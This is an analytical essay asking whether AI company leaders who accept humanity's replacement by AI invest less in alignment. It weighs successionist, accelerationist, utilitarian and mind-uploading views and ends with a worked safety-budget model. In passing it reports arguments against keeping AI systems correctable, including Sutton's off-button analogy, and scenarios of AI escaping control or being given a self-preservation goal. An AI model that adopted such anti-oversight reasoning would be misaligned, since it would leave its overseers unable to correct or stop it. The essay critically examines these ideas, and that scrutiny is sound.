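# Does indifference to human survival weaken AI developers' investment in alignment?

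## The claim and the steps it depends on

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most or all intellectual work. Many researchers, including some at these companies, think such systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. The companies therefore put some of their money and effort into alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend.

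A small number of people in and around the AI industry have said they would not mind if AI replaced humanity, and a few have said they would be glad. Critics worry that someone with that view who runs an AI company would see human extinction as no great loss, and so would spend less money and accept less delay to prevent it.

In its strongest form, the claim is that accepting the replacement of humanity causes a leader to invest less in alignment than the same leader would if he or she cared about human survival, with the company's money, technology and rivals unchanged. The second part of the claim is that this shortfall makes catastrophe more likely. A leader here is anyone with real say over a developer's budget, launches or staff, such as a chief executive or a controlling founder. The claim can hold without the leader wanting anyone dead, as long as he or she will accept a somewhat higher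 risk in exchange for something else, such as an earlier launch.

### What the terms cover

Developers invest more than money in alignment, and the other forms of investment may be more telling. Chips used for alignment experiments cannot be used to train the next product. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company chooses what they work on. A company that delays a launch for further testing loses revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. Following safety advice also counts, since a company that employs a large safety team but overrules it is investing less in safety than its payroll suggests.

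The claim depends on what "alignment" means. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, describe the alignment problem as ensuring that a superintelligent system acts in accordance with its operators' goals. An operator who wanted AI to inherit the world could work hard at alignment in that sense, succeed, and leave humanity no better off. The amount a developer spends on alignment would therefore not show whether the work was meant to benefit humanity.

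Acceptance of replacement means any view on which AI taking humanity's place would be tolerable or good. It includes both indifference, which gives human survival no weight of its own, and outright welcome. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers in San Francisco, gave an example of each in a conversation with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in June 2026. One influential figure came close to indifference, telling Sun that he was far more interested in what AIs will do with each other in a thousand years than in what happens to humans next year. Another worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things after superintelligence arrived. He thought AIs deserved the future more and wanted them in charge.

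The welcoming view is usually called successionism. Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes successionists as people who think AI is humanity's rightful heir and therefore that it is wrong to align AI with human values at all. They differ on how the handover should happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to a future in which digital species replace humanity as we know it.

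Expecting AI to replace humanity is different from accepting it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man who builds AI at a large laboratory and expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, adding that he feared something worse, that everyone might die. He does not accept replacement in the sense that matters here, and his fear gives him a reason to invest in alignment. His fatalism might still weaken his investment, since he also said that nobody can now stop superintelligence from coming, and people put little effort into what they think they cannot change. But that fatalism would be a belief about what effort can achieve, and a leader who treasured humanity could share it.

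Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label hides people who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds to computers. These people may not mind the end of the biological species, but they do not want an AI built from scratch to displace them, and their plan works only if the AI is aligned. Torres also separates those who want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans from those who want posthumans to take over entirely, and argues that coexistence would not last. That may be right, but a leader who sincerely hopes for coexistence has a reason to protect humans that an indifferent leader lacks.

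### Who has made the argument

The fullest recent case is *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) by Dan Hendrycks, who drafted the AI safety bill SB 1047. He argues mainly against total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing (pleasure minus suffering) across all beings that can feel.

A total utilitarian gives no preference to any species, so if AI systems turn out to be sentient, their wellbeing counts as much as human wellbeing. If they can also feel more pleasure per watt than people can, and exist in far greater numbers, then giving them the resources produces the most total wellbeing. Critics of utilitarianism have used such an imaginary creature, the "utility monster", as an objection for decades. Hendrycks points out that the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave it the kinder name "super-beneficiary", and described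 a compromise in which such beings would receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

The next step in Hendrycks's argument bears most on a company's choices. He allows that perhaps none of the utilitarians at AI companies would endorse human extinction. But he argues that nobody can steer the future precisely enough to guarantee both human survival and a near-maximal sum of wellbeing, and someone forced to choose between them may decide that extinction is a risk worth taking. His example is a public vote to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control. A utilitarian who believed that AIs would make better decisions might regard the result as a harmful "lock-in" and be tempted to release systems that could overturn it.

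Hendrycks also describes accelerationists, who want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use rather than wellbeing, and who reach much the same conclusion. He considers them the lesser threat. Based partly on estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch, he thinks utilitarian reasoning is more common among AI leaders. It also sounds compassionate, so people can voice it without causing alarm.

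The philosophical part of this case is stronger than the part about people. Hendrycks's evidence that utilitarians have influence is mostly biographical: marriages, a shared house and past associations that connect senior staff at Anthropic with effective altruism, a movement with utilitarian leanings. Such connections tell us little about whether someone would risk human survival. The essay also contains no figures on safety spending. Hendrycks places effective altruists in the leading alignment posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so if he is right, the people he fears direct the alignment work. His worry is then about what they would align AI to and when they might give up control, rather than how much they spend on alignment.

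David A. Price reported on the subject in a Wall Street Journal essay in October 2025. According to Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Price had been used to two camps, optimists who thought alignment was no problem and doomers who wanted to halt AI development. Then he met people who asked what the big deal was, and he called them "cheerful apocalyptics". Their most distinguished advocate is the computer scientist Richard Sutton, though Landymore notes that Sutton is not in charge at any big technology firm.

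Jaron Lanier, a founding figure in virtual reality, made the remark in Price's essay that matters more for companies. He said that the number of believers "is small" but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Sun similarly told Qureshi that she does not think the view is common inside the laboratories, but that so few people have the skill to build frontier AI that each one's private beliefs carry unusual weight. Agreement between two well-placed observers is some evidence, but both rely on private conversations and Sun withholds the names, so an outsider cannot check whether the influential people they have in mind control a budget or merely have a large audience.

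### The four steps

To get from such remarks to a smaller investment in alignment at a particular company, four things have to be true.

1. The leader accepts replacement.
2. That acceptance lowers the value he or she places on preventing catastrophe.
3. The leader has enough discretion to act on the lower value.
4. No counterpressure makes up the difference. (A counterpressure is a force that pushes a company toward safety whatever its leader believes: customers, reputation, staff or law.)

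If each of the four steps has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a damning quotation cannot establish the claim on its own, since it is evidence almost entirely about what the leader believes.

It is hard to establish even that a leader is indifferent to human survival. A remark may be a prediction or a provocation, or a friend may have reported it years later. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) recounts in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humans. However, he did not mention in that sentence what would happen to humans. Silence is not good evidence either. Hendrycks cites an xAI employee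 who announced that he had lost his job over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy", and infers that others keep quiet. This step would fail if the leader had a record of consistently treating human extinction as a grave loss over years. That evidence would be stronger if the leader had sometimes said so against their own interests.

The second step is that accepting replacement changes how much the leader values alignment. This step would fail if the leader could accept only a successor that required careful alignment work, or if the leader wanted to go on living.

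Evidence that the belief came after the behaviour would also weaken the claim. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) starts from the discomfort of people who know the arguments about AI risk and build AI anyway. Almost everyone wants to see themselves as good, and an ideology in which replacing humanity is noble, or at least inevitable, removes the discomfort. Kulveit therefore expects such ideas to spread among AI developers whether or not they are true. On this account, a company races first and its leader then adopts a philosophy that justifies racing. Talking the leader out of the philosophy would change little, because other justifications are available, such as "the risk is not that high", which Kulveit mentions as a popular one.

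Kulveit proposes a mechanism but offers no data. One commenter objected that a similar essay could explain away concern about AI safety, and that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. That seems fair, but the timing is still worth checking in any real case. If a company's safety effort was weak before its leader adopted the view and did not change afterwards, the belief is unlikely to be the cause.

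The argument requires that the person who is indifferent to human survival have discretion over the company's choices, and many of the most quotable believers don't. Samuel attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI good enough to deserve to replace humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, and she reports in Vox that a researcher from a major AI company cheerfully told the group it would be okay if humans did not survive at all. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since the former congressman Brad Carson went to disagree. And a single researcher seldom sets a launch date. A chief executive might, but a board, an investor or a government can take the decision away. So can competition. If rivals would punish any delay severely enough, a leader who loves humanity will ship on the same day as one who is indifferent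 to it. This step fails if evidence shows that the company would have made the same choices under another chief executive.

The claim also assumes that other pressures don't make up for the leader's indifference. A leader might hold the view, value prevention less, be free to act accordingly, and still invest just as much in alignment because customers refuse unreliable products, engineers threaten to leave, or the law requires tests. Evidence of this would be a company that spends, staffs and delays as much as comparable companies do, even though its leader holds the view. It would need to match them across the different forms of investment, because customers care whether this year's product does what they ask but may be unable to judge whether anyone could control a much more powerful system later.

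### Predictions about AI, and judgments about it

Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on AI into three doctrines. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build superintelligence to keep control of it and gain overwhelming military and economic power over everyone else. Holders of the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control, and most likely to die out or be permanently disempowered. Holders of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over a large share of human tasks while people, states and a recognisable economy carry on. Despite its name, the replacement doctrine is unrelated to successionism.

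All of these are forecasts. Acceptance of replacement is a judgment about whether an outcome would be bad, and in principle it can accompany any of them, but it matters more with some than with others. Someone who expects only automation sees little catastrophe to prevent and will spend little on preventing one, whatever they think of humanity. Yann LeCun, whom Amadori and colleagues list as putting the chance of extinction from AI at 0%, could consider large sums for this purpose a waste without having any successionist sympathies. Acceptance can matter most when a leader thinks loss of control is a real possibility, because a leader who is indifferent to that outcome lacks the main reason to pay for preventing it.

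Real leaders are hard to place in these categories. Amadori and colleagues treat essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as expressions of the replacement doctrine. But they also note that both men signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%. They acknowledge that many experts hedge across the categories.

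### Underinvestment without indifference

The claim about indifferent leaders is easily confused with a weaker one, that AI companies invest too little in alignment. The weaker claim may well be true, but it does not require anyone to be indifferent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares possible futures, from post-scarcity to extinction, by their value for human welfare, and concludes that there is "an alarming underinvestment" in safety and alignment research. Ordinary incentives could produce this underinvestment, because a company that delays a launch bears the cost itself, while everyone alive shares the benefit of the lower risk.

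Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, do mention individuals who want to replace humanity with more intelligent AI. They mention them at the end of a long list, after profit, national security, the intuition that the risks are insignificant, and the human talent for believing whatever suits one's interests. (They also raise a danger that has little to do with budgets: a person who would be happy to see humanity replaced could deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself.)

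A former and a current Anthropic employee also describe something other than indifference at the company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, wrote that the stakes are well understood there but that its people are "locked in a race to get there first", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believes the company is trying its best but says it does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

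*The Economics of p(doom)* measures the shortfall in spending against what would be best for humanity. Testing the claim about indifferent leaders requires comparing a company's spending with what the same company would have spent if its leader had not been indifferent. A company could spend far less than humanity needs and still spend exactly what it would have under a leader who dreaded extinction, so a finding that it spends too little does not establish the cause.

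## Which kind of replacement a leader would accept

A case against a particular leader usually begins with a quotation, which may only seem to show that the leader would accept the replacement of humanity. Even a clear quotation doesn't establish what kind of replacement the leader has in mind. This matters for alignment because someone who wants AIs to inherit the world and flourish has to worry that the AIs might be cruel or feel nothing.

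### Reading a leader's words

The best evidence is a text the leader wrote or a full transcript, because newspapers cut interviews and people misremember conversations. For example, the public knows Larry Page's much-quoted defence of digital life through Max Tegmark's recollection. Two summaries of the same Wall Street Journal essay, Landymore's and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, date the conversation two years apart.

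It also matters whether the speaker was predicting replacement or approving of it, and on what conditions. Richard Sutton helps show the difference because he has discussed the subject in public for more than a decade. He is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he recently co-founded an AI developer, Oak Lab. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reported in July that Oak Lab hopes to create an AI agent that can run on 20 watts of power.

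According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Sutton asked the audience at a 2015 talk to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. In 2023 he predicted that AI "could displace us from existence" and advised that "we should not resist succession". He told the magazine that biological extinction was not the point, since human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

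Sutton's best-known answer comes from the Wall Street Journal essay. Landymore's summary omits the question that prompted it, but the longer extracts on Slashdot show that Sutton was asked whether he would be at peace with it if AIs decided to wipe out humanity. He replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He added that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". His acceptance was conditional, and he may believe that the condition will never be met. Still, many people would refuse to accept the killing of everyone alive even if it did improve the universe, so his answer is some evidence that he gives human survival less weight than they do.

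He was more careful in a long interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, where he gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

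Someone who dreaded the outcome could accept all of this. Patel did accept it, and went on to say that he wanted to steer AI so that the change would be good for humans. (Alignment research is partly an attempt to build an exception to the fourth point, a more intelligent system that does not take power, so a leader who thinks the fourth point has no exceptions will expect that research to fail.)

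After predicting succession, Sutton encouraged people to think positively about it and to be proud of it as one of the great stages in the history of the universe. But he also said that some possible outcomes were bad, and that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

Sutton has sounded even milder since founding Oak Lab. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast recorded in 2026, a host asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right for the company. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said, adding that the world would become more interesting for humans. He may well mean it, but he was speaking to venture capitalists he had discussed investment with that same day, and most founders would have given them a similar answer.

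The 2015 talk gives a much less favorable impression of him than the Sequoia podcast. Most of what he has said fits the view that he expects replacement, would welcome a good version of it, and wants people to consent to it. Someone with that view accepts replacement but still cares a lot about what happens.

A leader who promises to prevent human extinction may be promising less than it seems, depending on how they define humanity. Bostrom has defined it as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under definitions like these, an AI could kill every person on Earth and humanity would technically survive. An interviewer would do better to ask about the people who are alive now.

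A leader can be comfortable with a world without humans and still be horrified by most ways of getting there. If everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity would end without anyone being killed, and some philosophers see nothing wrong with that. But even most philosophers who think human extinction would be good would consider it an atrocity if an AI seized control and killed eight billion people. Alignment researchers worry about a violent, involuntary catastrophe of this kind, so a leader who accepts only a peaceful ending has almost as much reason as anyone else to prevent that catastrophe.

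### Four positions and the work they support

"Alignment" covers several kinds of work, and a leader can fund one while opposing another. Some of it is meant to give an AI good values. Some is meant to keep an AI correctable, so that people can stop, retrain or overrule it if its goals turn out to be wrong. Other work protects humans more directly, for instance by checking whether a system would harm people, or by securing them a place in a world where AIs hold most of the power.

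A leader who holds any of the four positions below would accept the end of humanity as it is now, or at least a world in which humans have very little. The entries show how much reason each position gives a leader to support each kind of work. They leave out other reasons a leader may have, such as customers who want reliable products.

| What the leader would accept | Giving AI good values | Keeping AI correctable | Protecting humans |
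|---|---|---|---|
| Any more capable successor | Little reason | None, and perhaps a reason to oppose it | None |
| Only a worthy successor | Strong reason | Strong until the handover, then none | Weak |
| Whatever produces the most wellbeing | Strong reason | Strong while the AI's values are in doubt | Moderate if it costs little |
| Humans who merge with AI or become digital | Strong reason | Strong until the merger | Strong for those who expect to merge |

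### Any more capable successor

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. Samuel reports in Vox that Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive toward ever more intelligent systems. Verdon has also written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", where "substrate" means the material a mind runs on. If the universe already tends toward the right result, alignment is unnecessary and could even hold the process back.

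One sentence about substrates is weak evidence of indifference to human survival, however. Someone who hopes to upload his mind to a computer has no allegiance to biology either, and he wants to survive. The claim that e/acc would press on "even at the expense of humanity" is Samuel's summary. Verdon also has little direct say over alignment, since his company aims to build the world's most efficient computers, so any effect he has on alignment budgets would have to come through his admirers. The investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", which suggests real sympathy. Sam Altman's post to Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me", looks more like banter.

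Sutton most consistently opposes controlling AIs, though he sometimes sounds as if any more capable successor would satisfy him. In the Wall Street Journal essay, he asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing, and complained that people assume they should be able to control AIs. He had argued this at greater length at a conference in Toronto in 2023. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes him arguing that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that people should sometimes regard AIs as citizens and let them have their own goals. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles.

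This objection to keeping AIs correctable comes from a view about what humans owe to AIs, not from indifference to humans, and someone who cares deeply about humanity could share it. It might still affect alignment spending in much the same way as indifference would, since a leader who considers an off switch immoral is unlikely to fund research on making one work.

The comparison with children is weaker than it looks. Parents do not want an off button for their children, but they restrain small children constantly, and the police can stop an adult who turns violent. No child can copy itself a million times or outwit everyone who might intervene. Patel added that humans also raise the next generation of humans, and that if we expected that generation to be Nazis, we would be very reluctant to hand over power to them despite the kinship. Sutton answered that most people have never had much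 influence over who controls the atom bombs, and that he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad", so he is open to change. His complaint about the present is fair, but as Patel pointed out with the example of the Bolshevik Revolution, change is not always an improvement.

Sutton leaves some room for work on AI values. When Patel suggested teaching AIs to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, much as parents teach children, Sutton first asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on, then went along with teaching general principles. He also described a danger to AIs themselves. An AI that sent out copies of itself to learn and then absorbed what they had learned might take in viruses or hidden goals, which could warp it or take it over. An AI would have reason to protect itself from that, and a leader who cared only about AIs might want to protect it too. The protection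 would keep the AI's goals stable whether or not they were good for people.

Sutton is less accommodating about outside rules. In a speech in Edmonton, he counted calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of centralised control driven by fear, according to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*. The abstract of his February 2026 talk, in *The future of AI* (Sutton, 2026), also rejects centralised control "based on fear/safety" and recommends decentralised cooperation. These statements don't settle what Oak Lab will do, because a company can oppose a compulsory test and still run it. Sutton also plays down the connection between his philosophy and his work. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he said in the Edmonton speech that he spends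 his days programming algorithms and that philosophy is just a hobby.

At Oak Lab, the hobby may be hard to separate from the work. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that developers of large language models train, correct and then freeze them, so the model a customer uses no longer learns. He wants to build agents that never stop learning from experience. A developer can test a frozen model before release and expect it to behave much the same afterwards, but an agent that keeps learning may change after it has passed its tests. If Oak Lab succeeds, people will have a greater need than they do now for ways to notice and reverse bad changes. Sutton has said publicly that he dislikes the most obvious way.

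### Only a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the Worthy Successor symposium in New York, wants any successor to carry consciousness forward, a condition that Verdon, who trusts the universe, does not set. Samuel reports that Faggella told the audience consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing, and that humanity carries it at present. If AI could carry it much further and have blissful experiences that people cannot imagine, he suggested, we should let it.

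A leader who would accept only a worthy successor would have to reject an AI that felt nothing. In his podcast notes for *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, Faggella asks how people should "define and create a worthy successor", and says the series is about which futures would be preferable and which would not. Anyone who takes that task seriously has to work on what AIs value and whether they feel anything, and neither problem is close to being solved. Researchers have no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, and a language model trained on millions of human descriptions of joy can produce another one whether or not it feels joy. A sincere believer in worthy succession therefore has good reason to delay, perhaps for longer than a company that only wants its product to be safe for customers.

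Someone who believes in building a worthy successor to humanity also has a reason to keep AIs correctable, because the first attempt may turn out to be unworthy. Once they judge that a worthy successor has arrived, that reason disappears and human control becomes an obstacle. They have even less reason to support work that protects humans. Faggella told the symposium that people could tie all their moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" or else ask "the cosmic questions", and he plainly prefers the second.

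It matters who decides that an AI is worthy. A company leader would be judging the company's own product, probably with a launch date in mind, and may lower the standard. The researcher at the symposium who was comfortable with human extinction told Samuel that the human spirit would in some sense live on because developers had trained the AIs on human text. Every large language model on the market already meets that standard, so a leader who reasoned this way could sincerely believe in a worthy successor without ever spending more money to find out whether one existed.

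### The most wellbeing, whoever has it

Hendrycks mentions a compromise that gives humans 0.01% of resources and digital minds the rest. It comes from *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, in which Shulman and Bostrom discuss what humans would owe to minds that run on computers. They do not recommend getting rid of humans or assume that utilitarianism is true.

For a strict utilitarian, the compromise is nearly as good as giving the digital minds everything, since it gives up at most 0.01% of the possible total. It could also be very good for humans. If advanced AI made the world a million times richer, 0.01% of the new total would be a hundred times everything humanity has today. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that people on both sides should prefer the compromise to a gamble on getting everything, partly as a hedge against being wrong about morality.

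A utilitarian leader who accepted this compromise would have a reason to fund work that protects humans, but only if protecting them sacrificed little of the total value. A strict utilitarian who sets aside 0.01% of resources for humans gives up 0.01% of that value. A safety measure that lowered the chance of a flourishing AI civilisation by one percentage point would sacrifice about a hundred times as much, so the utilitarian would not think it worth adopting just to keep humans around. The AIs would also have to want to respect the compromise, because humans with 0.01% of the resources could not defend their share by force. Making the AIs want this is an alignment problem.

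Utilitarians have more reason than most to care about AI values, since almost all the wellbeing they hope for depends on those values. They also have a reason to keep AIs correctable while they are unsure what the AIs value. Hendrycks fears what utilitarians will do when they feel sure and the public disagrees.

### Merging with AI

Many people who expect the end of ordinary humanity plan to be part of whatever replaces it. Torres thinks the word "successionism" obscures this group. Some of them strongly object to handing the world to an AI that has no connection to existing people, and Torres expects them to quarrel in public more and more with those who would accept such an AI.

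This position matters more than the others for the largest companies, because the people Torres names run them. According to Torres, Altman does not appear to be a successionist, but he has argued that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, who has written that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and that they carry risks. Amodei describes this as something that could happen, which is not the same as approving of it. Torres, not Amodei, calls transcendence the ultimate goal, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the biological species should die out.

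A leader who hopes to live forever inside a computer has an unusually strong incentive to invest in alignment, because an AI that ignored his wishes would have no reason to upload him and might well kill him. Of the four positions, this one supports safety work most strongly. The motive is self-interest, which tends to hold up better under commercial pressure than concern for the universe does.

The weakness is that an AI aligned with its operator's goals may do nothing for anyone the operator means to leave behind. A biologist at the New York symposium told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and that people should then "take it off the leash". He said that only a select group would make it through. Torres doubts that coexistence would last because posthumans would see ordinary humans as useless and would want the resources humans use. That seems too quick, since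 people today support relatives who will never earn anything again and set aside land for animals. Whether posthumans would be as generous depends on what they valued, and nobody can assume that they would be.

### Does caring about the successor require alignment?

Defenders of succession can argue that they would not neglect alignment, because anyone who cares what the successor is like needs it as much as someone who wants humans to survive.

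The best support for the reply is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years. He argued that unless the future inherits human values in considerable detail, it will contain almost nothing of worth. Getting most of the values right may not be enough. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might find the single best possible experience and replay it forever. An AI that left out only the importance of conscious experience could fill the galaxy with art and science that nobody was there to enjoy.

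Some utilitarians answer that this begs the question. They accept that a future run by AIs might be worse by human standards, but ask why human standards should decide. They argue that nobody would be very worried if the objection were that the future might not reflect North American values. This reply has some force against the example of boredom, since a being that loved repetition might be perfectly happy. It fails against the example of consciousness, because a galaxy in which nobody feels anything is worthless by the utilitarian's standards too, and by Faggella's.

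Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took a more open view in *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, a 2018 essay. He allowed that an AI with different values from ours could still be a good successor, one to which it would be reasonable to hand over the world. He thought the question deserved serious study because the answer affects how bad it would be to fail at alignment. But he also warned against confusing whether an AI can suffer with whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. An AI that can suffer has a claim on people not to torment it, but that gives it no claim to run the world if what it wants is horrible. Successionists who argue that AIs have a right to inherit the future because they are conscious overlook this distinction.

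Yudkowsky and Christiano both make it hard to defend the view that any successor is acceptable. A different argument, which some effective altruists accept, makes alignment look less urgent even to people who care about the successor. It responds to people who want to delay AI because extinction would destroy a future that could contain enormous value, so that even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long wait. That reasoning works for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind, but an AI takeover would leave the AIs, and they might build a civilisation as large and happy as any that humans could have built. Someone who counts everyone's wellbeing equally would then see a much smaller loss. On this argument, people who want to delay AI for the sake of the future are relying, openly or not, on a preference for their own species.

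According to this argument, the deaths of living people matter, but people alive today also have a lot to lose from delay, because advanced AI might cure diseases that will otherwise kill them. Someone who thought the risk of extinction fairly low could reasonably want to go faster for their own sake.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as a human one. Its supporters reply that nobody knows whether it would be better or worse, so people should suspend judgment. But not knowing is a reason to wait. Humans who stay in control can still hand over power if they later discover that AIs are conscious and kind, whereas if AIs take control and turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to take it back. Even a utilitarian with no fondness for humans should see the value of keeping the choice open, at least for a while. The best answer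 is that humans might use their control to shut AIs out forever, which is the "lock-in" that Hendrycks expects utilitarians to fear. How long a utilitarian should be willing to wait depends largely on how likely that seems.

The reply on behalf of successionists therefore succeeds for work that gives AIs good values. Almost everyone who accepts replacement needs that work, except those who are content with any successor or who expect AIs to be good without help. The reply is weaker for other kinds of alignment work. A leader who wants a worthy successor could fund research on AI values generously but treat human oversight as temporary, end it years before a more cautious leader would, and do nothing to make sure that humans have a place afterwards. This difference might show up in spending on oversight even if it didn't in total alignment spending.

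### Indifference or optimism

Yudkowsky once wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. In essays from 2008, he recalled that as a teenager in the 1990s he had assumed a mind much smarter than ours would also be more moral, so it would work out what was right and do it. He also wrote at that time that if it came down to humans or superintelligences, he would side with the superintelligences. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to build a superintelligence quickly.

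He then began to study how to give an AI a morality, though he still half expected this to be unnecessary. The more he studied the problem, the less he believed that intelligence would solve it. He came to see intelligence as the ability to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. A superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and still not act on it. He gave up on reaching superintelligence quickly and made alignment his life's work.

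The young Yudkowsky was willing to see humans replaced, and he expected superintelligence to be good. Both views might explain why he was in such a hurry to build it. But if he had treasured humanity and still expected superintelligence to be good, he would have expected it to treat humans well and been just as eager to build it. His willingness to see humans replaced therefore added little to his hurry, because his optimism was enough to explain it.

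Yudkowsky's later history supports the same conclusion. Torres counts him among those who would still welcome posthumans replacing us, and quotes him wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. If Torres has read him correctly, Yudkowsky gave up his optimism about AI but kept at least some of his willingness to see humanity replaced, and he still became one of the most insistent advocates of alignment.

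It matters that he cared what the superintelligence would be like. If any capable successor would have satisfied him, learning that it might have terrible values would have given him no reason to change course. A leader who is indifferent to the outcome would not react to such news, whereas an optimist would. We may therefore be able to tell them apart by what they do when evidence suggests that AIs will have bad values.

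Yudkowsky is only one example, and he described the events himself several years later. He had no products or shareholders, so he had much less to lose by giving up on speed than a chief executive would. A leader with a valuable company might find it harder to stop being an optimist.

Sutton has not had to make that change. He told the Toronto conference that AIs and people could live together peacefully even when their goals differed, as people with different goals already do. According to Rifat, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, supported him by saying that the historical record contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That claim is surprising, since humans have driven many species extinct, usually without meaning to. But if Sutton believes it, he can reject the off button without being indifferent to human survival, because he does not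 expect anyone to need one. To find out whether he is also indifferent, an interviewer would have to ask what he would do if his own agents stopped cooperating with people. He insists that change be voluntary, which suggests that he would want to stop them, but his remarks about children suggest that he would be reluctant to build a way of doing so in advance.

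## How much the belief should change spending and launch dates

Even if the head of an AI company admitted to giving human survival no weight, it would be unclear how much less the company would spend on alignment. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the leader and destroy the company, and most people would spend a lot to prevent either. The size of the cut depends on how much those two losses matter to the leader, compared with how much weight a different leader would give to everyone else's survival.

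A simple model makes the comparison easier. Its numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of a real company's budget or risk.

### A model of the safety budget

A leader chooses how much to spend on safety, x, in billions of dollars. If the company spent nothing, the probability of catastrophe would be p0. Spending lowers it to

p(x) = p0·exp(−kx)

where k measures how much safety a billion dollars buys. Each extra billion removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left, so the first billion does the most good. The loss that the leader counts if a catastrophe happens is L. It includes the company's loss, the value the leader puts on his or her own life, and the weight he or she gives to the rest of humanity.

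The leader tries to make the cost of safety plus the expected loss as small as possible:

x + p(x)·L

Spending should rise until the last dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. That happens when k·p0·L·exp(−kx) = 1, so the best amount to spend is

x* = ln(k·p0·L) / k

Putting x* back into the formula for p(x) gives the residual risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe that remains after the company's safety spending. It comes to 1/(kL). (If k·p0·L is less than 1, even the first dollar costs more than it saves, and the leader spends nothing.)

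Suppose p0 is 5% and k is 0.5, so each billion dollars spent removes about 39% of the remaining risk. A caring leader counts $150bn for the company, $50bn for his or her own life and $1,800bn for humanity, $2,000bn in all. An indifferent leader agrees about everything else but leaves humanity out, so counts only $200bn.

| Leader | Loss counted | Safety spending | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
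| Caring | $2,000bn | $7.8bn | 0.1% |
| Indifferent | $200bn | $3.2bn | 1% |
| Indifferent, with an outside floor of $5bn | $200bn | $5bn | 0.4% |

The indifferent leader spends 59% less and runs ten times the risk. The two figures differ so much because the caring leader's last few billions each buy little safety. Together, they lower the risk from 1% to 0.1%, which means 72 million fewer expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Comparing only the two budgets would underestimate how much the belief matters.

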